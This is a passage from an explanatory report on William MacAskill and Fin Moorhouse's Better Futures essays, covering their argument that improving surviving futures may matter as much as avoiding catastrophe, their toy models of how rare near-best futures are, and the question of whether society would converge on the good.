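# Better Futures: MacAskill and Moorhouse on whether a good future has to be aimed at

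## What the series claims, and the thought experiment behind it

*Better Futures* is a series of essays on how to make the long-term future go well. The moral philosopher William MacAskill published it on 3 August 2025 through Forethought, the research organisation where he works. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays, and Philip Trammell co-wrote a supplement. The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter about as much as ensuring its survival. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best achievable. *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether society would reach that range anyway, through moral agreement or trade, and is mostly sceptical. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that some near-term events could change the quality of the future for as long as civilisation lasts.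 *How to Make the Future Better* proposes actions, and the supplement gives a more formal comparison between improving the future and ensuring survival.

### Surviving and Flourishing

People who try to help the very long run have mostly worked on preventing catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or a takeover by AI systems that pursue nothing of value. MacAskill thinks we may lose more by surviving but falling short of the best feasible future. He treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of the future's value this century, whether through extinction or through a takeover that leaves people alive in a world with almost nothing good in it. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe happens, as a share of the best feasible future's value.

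In the introductory essay, MacAskill puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible value. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise Surviving to 100% and the future's value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives, while leaving the risk unchanged, would raise the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. With Surviving still at 80%, raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

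The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. It equals S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), where S is the factor for surviving and F the factor for flourishing. If S is 95% and F is 5%, the ratio is 361; if they are 99% and 1%, it is 9,801. It falls to 1 when S and F are equal, so a person who gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving and expects survivors to reach 10% of what they could has no reason, on grounds of scale, to favour either problem. MacAskill concedes in his launch post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), that the argument fails for readers who think doom very likely.

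The 80% and the 10% are judgments that MacAskill describes as close to his own views. For survival, the launch post also cites other people's estimates of the risk: about 4% for extinction from the prediction site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 16% for all existential catastrophes this century. Only Ord's figure covers the same outcomes as MacAskill's, because extinction excludes a valueless world that still has people in it. In a reply on the LessWrong copy of the post, MacAskill put his own estimate of the risk a little below 20%, but nowhere near ten times lower. The 10% for Flourishing has no such outside support and rests on the arguments of the two essays with Moorhouse, so the 36 can't be evidence for those arguments.

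The thought experiment also compares two complete solutions, and nobody has either. MacAskill calls the doubtful tractability of work on Flourishing the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. Forethought's follow-up, *Is Flourishing Predetermined?*, weakens the case for Flourishing a bit more. An estimate of 10% for Flourishing might describe a future whose quality depends on what people do. It could also come from someone who is 90% sure that humanity will fail whatever anyone does, and otherwise fairly sure that it will succeed whatever anyone does, which leaves little to influence. Allowing for that uncertainty makes work on Flourishing look about half as promising. One argument, which MacAskill takes from Trammell, favors work on Flourishing. A world that needed saving is more likely to be badly coordinated, so a rescued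 future is probably worth less than the average surviving one.

### The gamble that fixes the scale

To give phrases like "10% as good" a precise meaning, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, on a well-informed view of the probabilities. They set its value at 1 and the value of extinction at 0. (MacAskill later agreed with a commenter that this should read "near-term extinction", because a species that died out gently after a billion good years would have had some value.) A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 0.9 of the best feasible value, and a mostly-great future has at least 0.5. These thresholds are only for convenience. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, even though only the second crosses a threshold.

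Any future in between gets its value from a comparison with a lottery, the method economists use to measure strength of preference. The lottery gives a probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the *p* at which the lottery is as good as having that future for certain. So a future is worth less than half if a 50–50 chance of the best feasible future or extinction would be better than having it for certain.

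"Better" here refers to what to hope for, not what to choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that someone could hope for the lottery's outcome and still think it very wrong to run such risks on other people's behalf. Even so, the claim is hard to accept. If mostly-great futures are as rare as they think, a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is better than the guarantee of any one of many futures that anyone today would call wonderful. They say that this is not obvious to them either.

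### Common-sense utopia

MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a society they call common-sense utopia. At any time, a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in it, on Earth or beyond. These people may do almost anything that does not harm others, and they can choose from a wide range of cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, the natural world has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

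Many people would consider this good enough, a view MacAskill and Moorhouse call "easygoing liberalism". Easygoing liberals care that people get to live the lives they want, and don't much mind which lives those are. On this view, abundance and freedom are more or less enough for a mostly-great future. Someone can hold the view without thinking well of the present. A person with severe chronic pain and an otherwise happy life may be doing badly today, yet need only a cure to have a nearly ideal life. Humanity might be in the same situation, with material abundance as the cure.

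*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that nine times out of ten ends in extinction within a few centuries, and otherwise leads to a future about as good as any could be. Their own intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia. They conclude that this intuition is mistaken, partly because such a society could lose most of its possible value in several ways without its inhabitants noticing anything wrong.

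One possible flaw in common-sense utopia concerns digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers. If there are many of them, they will probably far outnumber biological people. Common-sense utopia already excludes most of their suffering, so the flaw has to lie elsewhere. Perhaps humans own these beings as they now own software, and the beings lead tolerable lives when they could have led marvellous ones. Perhaps owning a being with moral status is wrong even when it enjoys its work. Or perhaps death is bad in itself, and every shutdown or large alteration of a digital mind is a death. Society could avoid these problems by granting digital beings full rights, including the vote. But if their population then grew faster than the human one, they would soon become the majority and control most of how society runs. For anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important, that future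 may have lost nearly everything worthwhile.

The nature of wellbeing raises the same difficulty. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its conscious experiences are good. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, and preference theorists say a life goes well when people get what they want. The disagreement hardly matters in practice today, because money, health and education help people on all three accounts. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose between them. If it filled the future with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call happiness machines, beings in permanent bliss without autonomy or growth, an objective-list theorist would see almost total loss. A strict hedonist would see a future of friendship, striving and art as a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported bliss. Whether the inhabitants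 were content would not show whether the choice was right, because people able to engineer their own preferences, and their children's, could make themselves content with nearly anything.

Common-sense utopia could also have too few people. On the total view in population ethics, a population's value is the sum of its members' wellbeing, and a hundred billion people is very few. A flourishing civilisation spread across a galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than one confined to a single solar system. Hardly anyone living in common-sense utopia would notice what was missing, since adding people does not make the existing ones better off. The total view may even favour vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare over a small population with excellent lives. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it, so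 those vast numbers could lower the total, and a future full of happy but very short-lived beings could be worse than extinction.

Population size is the most damaging of the three for common-sense utopia, because the description of that utopia already fixes the number, and no extra assumption is needed about what goes on there. It is also the easiest for an easygoing liberal to reject. Someone who doesn't already think that more happy people make the world better, other things equal, has been given no reason to see a population of a hundred billion as a failure.

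### No safe option

In each case, some moral views would regard another view's remedy as a catastrophe. Settling other star systems is perhaps the starkest example MacAskill and Moorhouse give. On some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. People who think a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would see this as giving up most of the good that was possible. Dividing the new resources is no easier. First come, first served could give them to whoever is most willing to grab them, and equal shares would give many of them to people who squander them.

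MacAskill and Moorhouse list many more ways a future society could go wrong, and they expect the list to be far from complete. A society might misjudge how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering, or ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might consist of near-identical lives tuned for wellbeing when variety matters, or tolerate an enormous gap between short-lived natural humans and long-lived enhanced ones. The stranger entries include neglecting bargains with civilisations too distant to contact, ignoring the possibility that the world is a simulation, and mishandling infinite value. The first generation able to lock in its values might do so without properly examining them. A society obsessed with avoiding moral error could also become overbearing and lose the openness it needs to learn. This is partly why MacAskill proposes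 no ideal end state and prefers to aim for what he calls viatopia, a position from which people could guide themselves to near-best outcomes.

One entry includes a numerical example. Suppose decision-makers in 2100 discount each successive year by 2% when they shouldn't discount at all, and can gain some benefit next year in exchange for losing half that benefit every year from 2250 onwards, for a million years. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the discounters would accept. Their arithmetic is slightly off, because even discounted at 2%, those losses add up to about 1.2 times the gain. If the losses start in 2300 instead, they shrink to about 0.44 times the gain, so the discounters do accept, though the undiscounted loss is roughly half a million times the gain. The corrected example still shows that a small mistake in a moral parameter, applied for long enough, can lose almost everything.

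### What history adds

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that errors of this size are normal. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid rank by birth. Prevailing moral beliefs, rather than a shortage of resources, sustained these practices, and often it wasn't obvious even to the victims that the practices were wrong. The essay calls this a moral catastrophe, meaning a sufficiently large loss of value, regardless of who is to blame.

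They think today's world also falls well short of what it could have been. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, which may be enough to cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. They add that people can reach the same verdict without caring about animals. A religious believer sees a world mostly following the wrong faith or none. An opponent of abortion sees over 70 million abortions a year, more than a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the loss of species, and socialists to extreme inequality. Each thinks the world has lost a significant part of what it could have been, though none of them need think it worse than extinction or worse than it used to be.

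This gives some support to the claim about common-sense utopia, though less than it first seems. The historical wrongs show that whole societies can overlook something terrible. But slaves were not free and did not get what they wanted, so abolishing slavery is a move *towards* common-sense utopia, and an easygoing liberal can accept all of these examples. The survey of present-day views has a similar weakness. People with minority moral views will find fault with a world shaped mostly by others, and the easygoing liberal doesn't share the complaints about sexual propriety or lost faith. Factory farming is a better precedent, because the beneficiaries are comfortable and the victims have no voice. Digital beings could well be in the same position as the animals.

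A larger problem is that the examples show that a free, rich and contented society could be missing most of the available value, but not how likely this is. With twelve ways to fail, the chance of failing could be 5% or 95%, depending on how likely each mistake is and whether the mistakes tend to occur together. MacAskill's research agenda includes the question of how likely a society is to get many things right and some crucial thing wrong, but a critical review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, doubts that anyone could answer it. To show that good futures are rare, MacAskill and Moorhouse need something more, such as their model of value as a product of many factors, in which a bad score on one factor ruins the total.

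MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest why the opposing intuition might mislead. People often believe that life would be nearly perfect if only they had some particular thing, then get it and want more. Futures that seem just within reach may look near-best for the same reason. This explains how the intuition could arise without being accurate, but it can't show that the later, more demanding judgement is accurate. Reactions to imagined utopias are also weak evidence in general. Cold Takes' *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports a survey of several hundred people in which no described utopia averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. It would be a mistake for either side to rely on this result, because it measures how appealing a description sounds, not how the world it describes compares with a lottery over extinction.

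### The "missing mood"

On a scale that runs from extinction to the best possible future, a splendid world can look worthless only because a far better one was possible. If common-sense utopia scores a hundred-thousandth, it is almost level with extinction. Moorhouse raised this problem himself in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), where he called it a potential "missing mood" in the framing. He wrote that such a future would be wildly better than the world today, not barren or hollow, and that the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be entirely real and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

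This addresses the mood but doesn't change the ranking. If common-sense utopia is worth a hundred-thousandth as much as the best feasible future, then a 1-in-50,000 chance of that best future, with extinction in all other cases, is better than guaranteed common-sense utopia. Anyone who recoils from that disagrees with the valuation itself, and reminding them how lovely common-sense utopia would be gives them more reason to disagree. Elsewhere in the thread, Moorhouse allows that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one, which leaves them some room to reject the gamble.

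### What a reader need not accept

MacAskill says in *Introducing Better Futures* that the series does not require consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. He asks which long-run outcomes are good. A reader can agree with every answer and still hold that some means are forbidden, or that people alive now have special claims that would generally favour work on survival. The essays are of little use to someone who denies that outcomes can be better or worse, though MacAskill suspects that even this person needs some substitute for "better" to explain what is wrong with a future in which a trillion people are tortured.

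He does not require moral realism either, the view that there are facts about value independent of what anyone thinks. Where he writes of the "correct" moral view, an antirealist can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This changes what a narrow target is, because a realist thinks everyone is looking for the same small region, while for antirealists there may be as many small regions as there are people reflecting. MacAskill grants in a footnote that whether a reader leans towards realism or antirealism could affect their conclusions about how easy eutopia is to reach.

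The scale requires that, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a very substantive assumption. Someone who thinks that a planet of artists and a galaxy of simple bliss cannot be ranked will find no probability at which the gamble is exactly as good as the alternative. For that person, the question of what fraction of the best future humanity will get has no answer.

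## Formal models: which moral views make the best futures rare

How rare good futures are depends on how much value each possible mistake would remove and how those losses combine. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse study this with a toy model in which value is the product of several factors. They then survey the ways a moral view could turn resources, goods and bads into a single value, and conclude that mostly-great futures are rare on most plausible views.

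### Value as a product

In the toy model, a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of *N* things that matter, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Its value is the product of the scores. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average score is 0.78, but the product is 0.021.

Suppose the scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5 for any number of factors, but the mean value of a future with N factors is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, the mean is 0.031. A future at the 75th percentile is then worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48, about 14 times as much.

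MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on it, say below 1%, when people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. The likelier such futures are, the more "easygoing" the view. The series defines a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile. With five independent factors, the value at that percentile is 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs at least half that, 0.32. About 0.6% of futures reach it, which only just makes the view fussy. Measured against the 99.9th percentile, the share would be 1.6%, above the 1% threshold.

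MacAskill and Moorhouse do not vary the model's assumptions. The 0.6% and 1.6% figures and the table below are this report's own calculations. The table uses five factors and the 99.99th-percentile benchmark throughout.

| Assumption about the five factors | Mean value | Mean as a share of the best feasible future | Futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each between 0 and 1, multiplied | 0.031 | 5% | 0.6% |
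| The same, but all five rise and fall together | 0.17 | 17% | 13% |
| Independent, each between 0.8 and 1, multiplied | 0.59 | 64% | 95% |
| Independent, each between 0 and 1, averaged | 0.50 | 55% | 62% |

The model can support almost any conclusion, depending on its inputs. Some correlation between the factors seems likely, since a society that is good at noticing its mistakes would probably score better on most factors. The range of the scores matters even more. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 gives a rich, peaceful society a one-in-ten chance of scoring below 0.1 on autonomy, and there is no evidence for that figure or any other. But for the size of the future, the uniform distribution probably makes high scores too likely, since a total utilitarian would give a civilisation that stayed around one star a score of practically zero.

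The choice to multiply also needs a defence. Total utilitarianism is multiplicative, because a vast population of the wrong kind of being is worth almost nothing. For other views, MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on analogies. Wealth is roughly lognormally distributed, as it would be if it were the product of many contributing factors. Someone who has everything except good mental health may be closer in wellbeing to the median person than to the best-off. The wealth example shows that some quantities behave like products, which is little reason to think moral value does. The wellbeing example is better, but the person in it also resembles the easygoing liberal's patient, who needs only a cure.

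One critical review of the series objects to the assumption that every factor is above zero. This rules out futures worse than extinction, yet a civilisation could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or abuse its digital beings. Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely.

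The model is hard to extend to futures worse than extinction. If two factors could be negative, their product would be positive, so a future that was disastrous in both respects could count as good. If only one can, for instance average welfare on a scale from −1 to 1, then half of all futures are worse than extinction and the mean is exactly zero. Increasing any other factor, such as the size of the civilisation, then does good when welfare is positive and harm when it is negative. This makes the quality of the future more important, but some ways of making humanity more capable could do harm.

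### When value grows in step with resources

The more systematic argument starts from how much value a civilisation could achieve with given resources. On a linear view, twice the resources allow twice the value. Total utilitarianism is the standard example. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside superlinear views, on which value grows faster than resources, because these would favour accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. They also set aside views on which value grows ever more slowly but without limit, because these share most of the problems of linear and bounded views.

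About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, if the other galaxies were not used for anything very good. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a mostly-great future needs almost all of these galaxies' resources, put to almost exactly the best use. This slightly overstates what their threshold requires, since using half the galaxies perfectly, or all of them half as well as possible, would be enough.

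MacAskill and Moorhouse also think widespread settlement is likely if humanity survives, so most of the difficulty lies in how people use the resources. On linear views, each region of space contributes independently to total value. There should then be some arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be the size of a planet, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer no bigger than a sugar cube. If likely uses of resources yield less than half as much value per unit as this arrangement, no amount of expansion will make the future mostly great.

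MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most uses of resources to achieve far less than half the value of the best use, because they think value per unit of resources is fat-tailed, with a few uses far better than the rest. They quote Bertrand Russell, who would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who thought the seconds of bliss that came with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. In a survey they cite, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence relies on memory and covers only the intensity of experiences, not the resources needed to produce them. Still, the argument doesn't need an extreme ratio, and it would be surprising if a civilisation that wasn't looking for the best use of matter came within a factor of two of it.

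MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one way a classical utilitarian might avoid the conclusion that the best futures are rare. The utilitarian might care most about the chance of creating infinite value, or about bargains with civilisations too distant to contact. Extra resources would then bring diminishing returns, because people would try the most promising projects first. But a future devoted to such projects would still be very unusual.

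### Limits on the value of the universe

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars, and common-sense utopia occupies one planetary system, so the gamble is better by a factor of around 10¹⁷. This is a notorious problem for linear views, and many people take it as a reason to think that value is bounded, meaning that no world, however large, can contain more than some fixed amount of it.

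MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a limit on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference. The universe is far larger than the part anyone can observe, and may be infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, and humanity can change the total value only slightly. A curve that flattens out is still almost straight over such a small change, so the value of humanity's contribution is close to proportional to its resources, and the view is about as fussy as a linear one. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) supports this by showing more generally that, under certain circumstances, a wide range of theories that don't simply add up value, including average utilitarianism, converge in their implications with theories that do.

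MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have since worked out a bounded theory for which this step is less secure. In Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (2026), the value of an experience depends on its welfare and on how many similar experiences exist. Near-duplicates add less and less, so each region in the space of possible experiences can hold only a limited amount of value. If alien lives are very unlike ours, they occupy other regions and don't affect the ranking of humanity's options. Humanity could then come close to the limit in its own regions, and its contribution would stop being linear. *The Saturation View* concedes that this may not hold in an infinite universe, where other civilisations have probably filled every region already.

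Even if the theory succeeds, it doesn't make good futures common. In *The Saturation View*, a reply to readers' comments on the draft, MacAskill says that eutopia would still be a very narrow target. A future full of joyful and highly varied lives, all descended from human ways of living, could miss most of the value available because it left out AI and alien-like forms of life. Elliott Thornley objects to favoring variety in this way because moving from identical excellent lives to varied ones makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that anyone who sees intrinsic value in art or nature already accepts trades of this kind. He does not claim that the theory is better than the total view.

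### Limits on the difference humanity makes

MacAskill and Moorhouse look for an easygoing view among theories that ignore the rest of the universe and limit the value of the *difference* humanity makes. The limit has to be low, because a very high one would leave the view nearly linear over everything humanity could do.

These theories violate stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. For example, suppose a theory counts any gain above 5 as 5, and the rest of the universe is worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. Option A adds 5 in either case, for a total of 5 or 9. Option B adds 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, for a total of 10 or 6. B is better by stochastic dominance, because its equally likely totals are 6 and 10 rather than 5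 and 9. But the theory counts B's gains as 5 and 2, an average of 3.5, and A's as 5 in both cases, so it ranks A higher.

Someone who accepts that drawback must then choose how to combine goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as suffering ones. Separate aggregation applies the limit to each and then adds the results, *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*). Joint aggregation subtracts the bads first and applies the limit to what is left, *v*(*g* − *b*). The two methods can rank worlds differently. Let *v*(*x*) be *x*/(1 + *x*) for goods and *v*(−*x*) be −*x*/(1 + *x*) for bads, and compare a world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a world with 5 units of good and no bad. Separate aggregation gives the first world 0.41 and the second 0.83, so the second is better. Joint aggregation gives the first 0.90 and leaves the second at 0.83, which reverses the ranking.

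Separate aggregation is extremely fussy about bads. If goods and bads count symmetrically, and common-sense utopia in a single planetary system gets more than halfway to the upper limit, then one system's worth of bads gets more than halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation that settled all 10²² stars and used one part in 10²² of its resources for bads would therefore fall short of mostly great, however wonderful the rest was. The same share of the world's $400 trillion of wealth today is about four millionths of a cent. If bads weigh more than goods, an even smaller share would be enough to prevent a mostly great future.

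Joint aggregation avoids this. A future with a sizeable fraction of bads can still be mostly great, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the resulting view is probably easygoing. Their objection is "scale-tipping". If *N* units of good exactly offset one unit of bad, a future with a million galaxies of bads and *N* million galaxies of goods has zero net value, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole future mostly great. They find it strange that such a tiny change could matter so much.

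Scale-tipping is strange, but separate aggregation gives equally strange results. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.6, then 10²² wonderful planetary systems plus one terrible one are worth about 0.4 in total. A single small utopia is therefore better than the same utopia repeated across the universe with one terrible system added. Someone who rejects joint aggregation because of scale-tipping should find this hard to accept too, and this result is what makes the separate view fussy.

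The other objection concerns very bad futures. If badness has no lower limit, the worst future can be so much worse than the best one is good that even a small chance of it makes extinction preferable. If the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000, for example, a chance of it greater than about 1 in 10,000 would be enough, even if the best feasible future were certain otherwise. If badness does have a lower limit, then in a world already close to that limit, a little more happiness can outweigh almost any amount of further suffering, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say "seems totally wrong".

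MacAskill is more forgiving of this in his later work. The default version of the theory in the 2026 draft has a lower limit and so faces what Forethought calls the "cheap suffering" problem. He considers the theory's handling of very negative worlds the strongest argument against it, but thinks the only ways to avoid cheap suffering are to accept fanaticism about tiny probabilities or to stop maximising expected value. That seems right, and it weakens the case against easygoing views, because linear views imply fanaticism and so every option on the list has at least one terrible implication.

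MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that the easygoing view covers only a small share of the possible views. This shouldn't count for much, because the size of that share depends on how someone classifies the views, and a reader could reasonably be more confident in one category than in all the others combined.

### Comparing views under uncertainty

Since none of these views is clearly right, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what someone who is unsure between them should do. They give three views a probability of one third each and assign illustrative values.

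| Moral view | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Averaging across the three views gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.533, enough to make it mostly great. But averaging this way requires treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. Nothing in the views supports that, because each one determines only the ratios between its own differences in value. Its zero point and unit are set by convention, like those of a temperature scale.

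MacAskill and Moorhouse have a good argument against this convention. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. Anyone who kept that future's value at 1 would have had to divide the value of every familiar good, on that view, by the same factor. It would be absurd to give a moral view so much less weight because the universe turned out to be bigger.

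They suggest comparing the views in pairs instead. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both count bads linearly, so they plausibly agree on how bad the worst future is. The two bounded views plausibly agree on how good the best future is. Making the table match these comparisons requires multiplying the unbounded row by 10,000. On the unbounded view, common-sense utopia then has a value of 1, close to the 0.8 it has on the other views, while the best feasible future has a value of 10,000. Averaged across the three views, common-sense utopia is now worth about 0.00026 of the best feasible future, down from 0.533.

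The same rescaling can reverse a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Suppose eutopia is as good as the best feasible future and dystopia as bad as the worst. With the original table, the safe option averages 0.53 and the ambitious one −333, because the risk of dystopia counts so heavily on the view bounded only above. After rescaling, the safe option averages 167 and the ambitious one 1,667. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the same reversal with their own figures. A third method, which gives each view the same spread of values over a fixed range of outcomes, puts the safe option only slightly ahead.

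They take this as tentative support for fussiness, since the methods they find most plausible give the unbounded view more influence over choices between good futures. They also mention an opposing argument. Before knowing what the world is like, a supporter of the unbounded view would want most of their influence in worlds where they could create even more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount, which would leave them little say here. Because three defensible methods give such different answers, moral uncertainty doesn't provide much independent evidence that the target is narrow.

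### What the scale leaves out

All of these calculations need a number for how good each future is. MacAskill and Moorhouse get these numbers from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard basis of expected utility theory. Completeness, described earlier, requires that any two prospects can be ranked. Transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two prospects, with the same probability, never changes which is better.

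Continuity excludes the view that no chance of bliss, however high, could make up for a risk of torture. Independence excludes giving extra weight to the worst case when judging a gamble. Completeness excludes the view that some futures can't be ranked.

Philosophers were arguing about completeness well before the series. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that people constantly have incomplete preferences and argue for revising decision theory to accommodate them. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, develops a theory of this kind in response to a puzzle that might also show that rational preferences have to be complete. *Bracketing Cluelessness* uses incomplete rankings and imprecise probabilities to model ignorance about the effects of our actions, and presents the resulting theory as a challenge to longtermism. *Incommensurability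 and intransitivity in longtermism* argues that two futures might be "on a par", a relation proposed by Ruth Chang that differs from better, worse and equally good.

*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues for completeness from two modest-looking principles. The first is that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second is that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. With a few further assumptions, these principles rule out gaps in the ranking of individual lives and many kinds of gap in the moral ranking of outcomes. That makes completeness easier to defend, though someone sure that some futures can't be compared could reject one of the principles.

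The series' question can still be meaningful when a moral view leaves some futures unranked. Suppose someone thinks the future they expect if humanity survives is better than any gamble with less than a 20% chance of the best feasible future, worse than any with more than a 70% chance, and not comparable with the gambles in between. Flourishing is then a range from 0.2 to 0.7, and there is no answer to whether that future is mostly great. If Surviving is 80%, perfecting the surviving futures would still do between 1.7 and 16 times as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. If the range extended above 0.8, there would also be no answer to which of the two does more good.

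## Evidence from history, motives and trade: would people get there anyway

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection also produced flight, more than once, without anyone trying. MacAskill and Moorhouse open Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) with these examples to show that a mostly-great future could be likely even if it is a small target.

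MacAskill and Moorhouse consider three routes to a good future. Most people might come to want whatever is best and work out what that is. Only a minority might do this, but get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. Or nobody might aim for what is best, but other motives might produce the same outcome. In a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, they set aside a fourth possibility, that people with the right values win by force, because they see no reason to think such people would be better at winning.

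### Most people aim at the good

Suppose Alice gives money to the poor because she thinks this is the best use of it. If she would switch after learning that something else did more good, she is aiming at the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants to do whatever is best and may try to find out what that is. If she would keep giving to the poor anyway, she wants to help the poor and happens to believe that this is best. Some philosophers find the *de dicto* motive fetishistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be essential, because hitting a narrow target would be a strange coincidence if nobody were looking for it.

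A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay were optimistic about this route. They thought that under the right conditions even a global dictator would have a good chance of finding out what makes the future valuable and bringing it about.

What people already agree on gives this some support. People with very different worldviews value health, wealth and autonomy, and some of their moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth help with almost any goal, so agreement about them is weak evidence of what people would do once they had plenty. Hedonists and preference theorists, for example, would want different things once they could design new kinds of mind. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, when the US government was pushing hard to end polygamy,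 the Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The way values have changed looks more promising, but the change has several possible explanations. The World Values Survey, an international series of opinion surveys, shows a shift from traditional to secular values, and from concern with survival to self-expression, as societies industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that anyone with modern values will see a drift towards them as progress. The drift might be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars. It might suit economies that need human labour, and stop once machines do the work. Or trade and the fear of war might have rewarded conformity. These explanations fit the trend so far about as well as moral learning does, so the survey can't show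 that the trend would continue in a far richer society.

The trend may not be global. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), which *Convergence and Compromise* cites in a footnote, finds a growing gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world over the last 40 years. Acceptance of homosexuality, divorce and abortion, for example, rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but held steady or fell in Africa and Asia. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not vetted the paper, and that results like these depend on which values researchers pick and how they weight them. If the finding is right, it undercuts the claim that humanity is converging now, but it has less bearing on what people would believe after far more reflection.

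MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a great deal of reflection to drive people apart. Two people who leave the same spot and walk 10 metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they may not be. In their model, moral views change at random, and the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart on average. But the model assumes that reflection doesn't draw people towards any particular view, which is the point in dispute. If good arguments kept bringing people back towards one view, the distance would level off.

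### Whether wealth makes people generous

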